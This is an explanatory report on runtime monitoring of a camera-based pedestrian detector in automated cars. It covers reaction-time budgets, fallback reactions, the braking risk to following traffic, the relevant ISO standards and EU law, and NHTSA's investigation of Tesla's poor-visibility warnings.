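At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres per second. The following budget assumes YOLOv5s on a V100, a monitor that takes 3.3 milliseconds like the one by Rahman and colleagues, and a rule that the car reacts only after five rejected frames in a row:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next camera frame, at most | 33 ms | 0.46 m |
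| YOLOv5s, including NMS | 7.4 ms | 0.10 m |
| Monitor | 3.3 ms | 0.05 m |
| Waiting for four more frames at 30 frames a second | 133 ms | 1.85 m |
| Total | 177 ms | 2.46 m |

The processing time of the detector and the monitor counts only once because they finish each frame before the next one arrives. If the brakes need another 200 milliseconds to build up pressure, the car travels a further 2.8 metres. Full braking on a dry road then takes 12.1 metres, which brings the total to about 17.3 metres.

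Waiting for agreement accounts for three quarters of the distance in the table, and 1.85 metres can be enough to cause a collision. With the wait, a car that would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian hits her at about 20 km/h.

The same rule delays the reaction longer on slower hardware. An ordinary processor needs about a tenth of a second to run YOLOv5s on one image, so waiting for four more frames takes 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels 5.6 metres. Developers would do better to specify the wait in milliseconds than in frames.

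The car could stop accelerating and build up some brake pressure after the first rejected frame, then brake hard only if the next four frames confirm the alarm. If the alarm is false, the passengers will hardly notice.

### Four ways to react

The mildest reaction is to trust the camera less and another sensor more. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis written partly at BMW, Kuhn (2022) trained a separate monitor for each sensor and weighted the sensors by their predicted probability of success. In a simple version, a camera with a probability of 0.3 would get 25% of the weight and a lidar with 0.9 would get 75%. Kuhn's method improved the performance of a multi-sensor detector by 4.6%.

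This helps only if the other sensor can detect the object and doesn't suffer from the same problem. A second camera facing the same way, for example, may perform just as poorly in low sun. The car should also keep using the weaker sensor's detections, since a pedestrian whom YOLOv5 detects through a dirty lens may well be real.

Slowing down helps if YOLOv5 still detects people, but only at short range. If r is the range at which it detects them reliably, t is the time before the brakes act and a is the available deceleration, the speed v has to satisfy

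v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ r

Suppose that fog cuts the detector's range to 10 metres on a wet road. With a reaction time of t = 0.38 seconds and a braking deceleration of a = 5 m/s², the car can stop within that range only if it drives no faster than about 30 km/h. To set such a limit, the developer must first measure on labelled images how the detector's range shrinks in fog. If YOLOv5 can't detect an object at any distance, for example an animal for which it has no class, a lower speed only makes the impact less violent. At 30 km/h, the car has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h.

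Stopping is the right reaction when the remaining sensors can't cover the road ahead and no driver can take over. However, until it stops, the car has to drive with perception that the monitor has flagged as unreliable. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, a car that stops because its driver hasn't responded should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². Braking at this limit from 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. Stopping on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway may also create a worse danger than the one the car was avoiding.

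Handing over to a driver takes the longest. Under the same regulation, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 50 km/h, the car covers 139 metres in that time. A handover can therefore help with approaching dusk or thickening fog, but not with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. It also requires a driver who is awake and able to understand the situation quickly.

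Kuhn tried to gain time by predicting disengagements, the moments when a human has to take over from an automated driving system. He trained a classifier on recorded disengagements, combining camera images, planned paths, and data such as speed and steering angle. It predicted over 86% of the failures seven seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate of just under 15%. At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in seven seconds, but a driver who gets a warning in one of every seven uneventful situations will soon stop paying attention to it. The classifier predicted failures of a whole driving system, so the result doesn't show how early a monitor could predict a detection error by YOLOv5.

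### Braking for nothing

Needless braking mainly endangers people in the car behind. Suppose another car follows at 50 km/h with a gap of one second, or 13.9 metres, and its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian who isn't there, the driver behind would have to brake at about 19 m/s² to avoid a collision, more than twice what a car can manage. If the car in front brakes at 2 m/s², the driver behind needs to brake at only about 2.3 m/s².

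Gentle braking therefore requires a much less certain alarm than hard braking does. The calculation also explains why a car might check the traffic behind it before deciding how strongly to react. If no vehicle is following, braking for a false alarm causes the passengers some discomfort and little other harm.

It is less clear how dangerous needless braking is in practice. In July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla cars, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). That finding concerns cars with a driver who can press the accelerator, and it would be risky to apply it to a monitor that brakes much more often or to a car without a driver.

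### What standards and the law ask for

The EU's AI Act does not demand monitoring mechanisms for cars, although Liao and colleagues write that both the Act and ISO 21448 demand them in safety-critical autonomous systems. Their claim is partly true of ISO 21448.

Three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents apply here. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a damaged memory chip that changes YOLOv5's weights. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. If the analysis calls for a safety mechanism, it must detect the fault and bring the car into a safe state before the hazard can arise. The standard therefore also applies to the time budget above. If YOLOv5 runs exactly as its developers built it but still misses a pedestrian, that is not a fault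 as ISO 26262 uses the term.

ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for some situations. In the standard, a "triggering condition" is a circumstance, such as low sun, that exposes this weakness. Manufacturers must look for these conditions, reduce the risk, test the result, and watch for new problems after the car goes on sale. A runtime monitor is one way to reduce the risk, and its alarms can supply data from the field, but the standard doesn't require a monitor that checks every frame.

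ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adapts the ideas of both standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI component, suitable training data, and measures during operation, which can include monitoring. None of the three documents sets a minimum share of errors that a monitor must catch or a maximum number of false alarms, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify these values.

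The detailed duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, don't apply directly to AI in cars. Article 2(2) of the text adopted in 2024 exempts products that fall under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's rules for approving motor vehicles, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144. Articles 107 and 109 instead oblige the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

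Those requirements cover automatic event logs, human oversight and robustness, and they mention backup or fail-safe plans as one possible way to achieve robustness. They don't name a runtime monitor for a detector, so the Act does not itself require a manufacturer to monitor YOLOv5 in a car, though later vehicle rules may. UN Regulation No. 157 comes closer to such a requirement, because it requires automated lane-keeping systems to detect conditions that shorten the range of their sensors and to compensate for them, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

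### Tesla's warning for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, like YOLOv5, has to find road users in camera images, and its warnings for poor visibility show how an alert can come too late. Tesla introduced these warnings in 2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the first stage of the investigation, which ran from October 2024 to March 2026 and covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to recognise the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

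When the software never detects a vehicle, there is no bounding box to check, just as when YOLOv5 misses a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, an alert half a second before impact leaves the driver only about 7 metres to react.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It covers about 800,000 more vehicles and six more incidents. The agency is also concerned about the updated version of the warning function. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, so there may have been more.

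In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla much of what one would want to know about any monitor. It asks how long after an obstruction comes into view the system recognises it, and how long the system then takes to alert the driver and to disengage. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

A monitor can detect fog in time and still fail if the driver doesn't notice the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks for any tests of how this change affected drivers' ability to respond.

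In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes made the system miss more real hazards. Tesla was due to answer by 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for this question to 23 September because Tesla needed more time to collect the documents. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

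NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed failures and correct acceptances for two versions of the warning function, along with the thresholds. The public would need such figures to judge the function, but Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.
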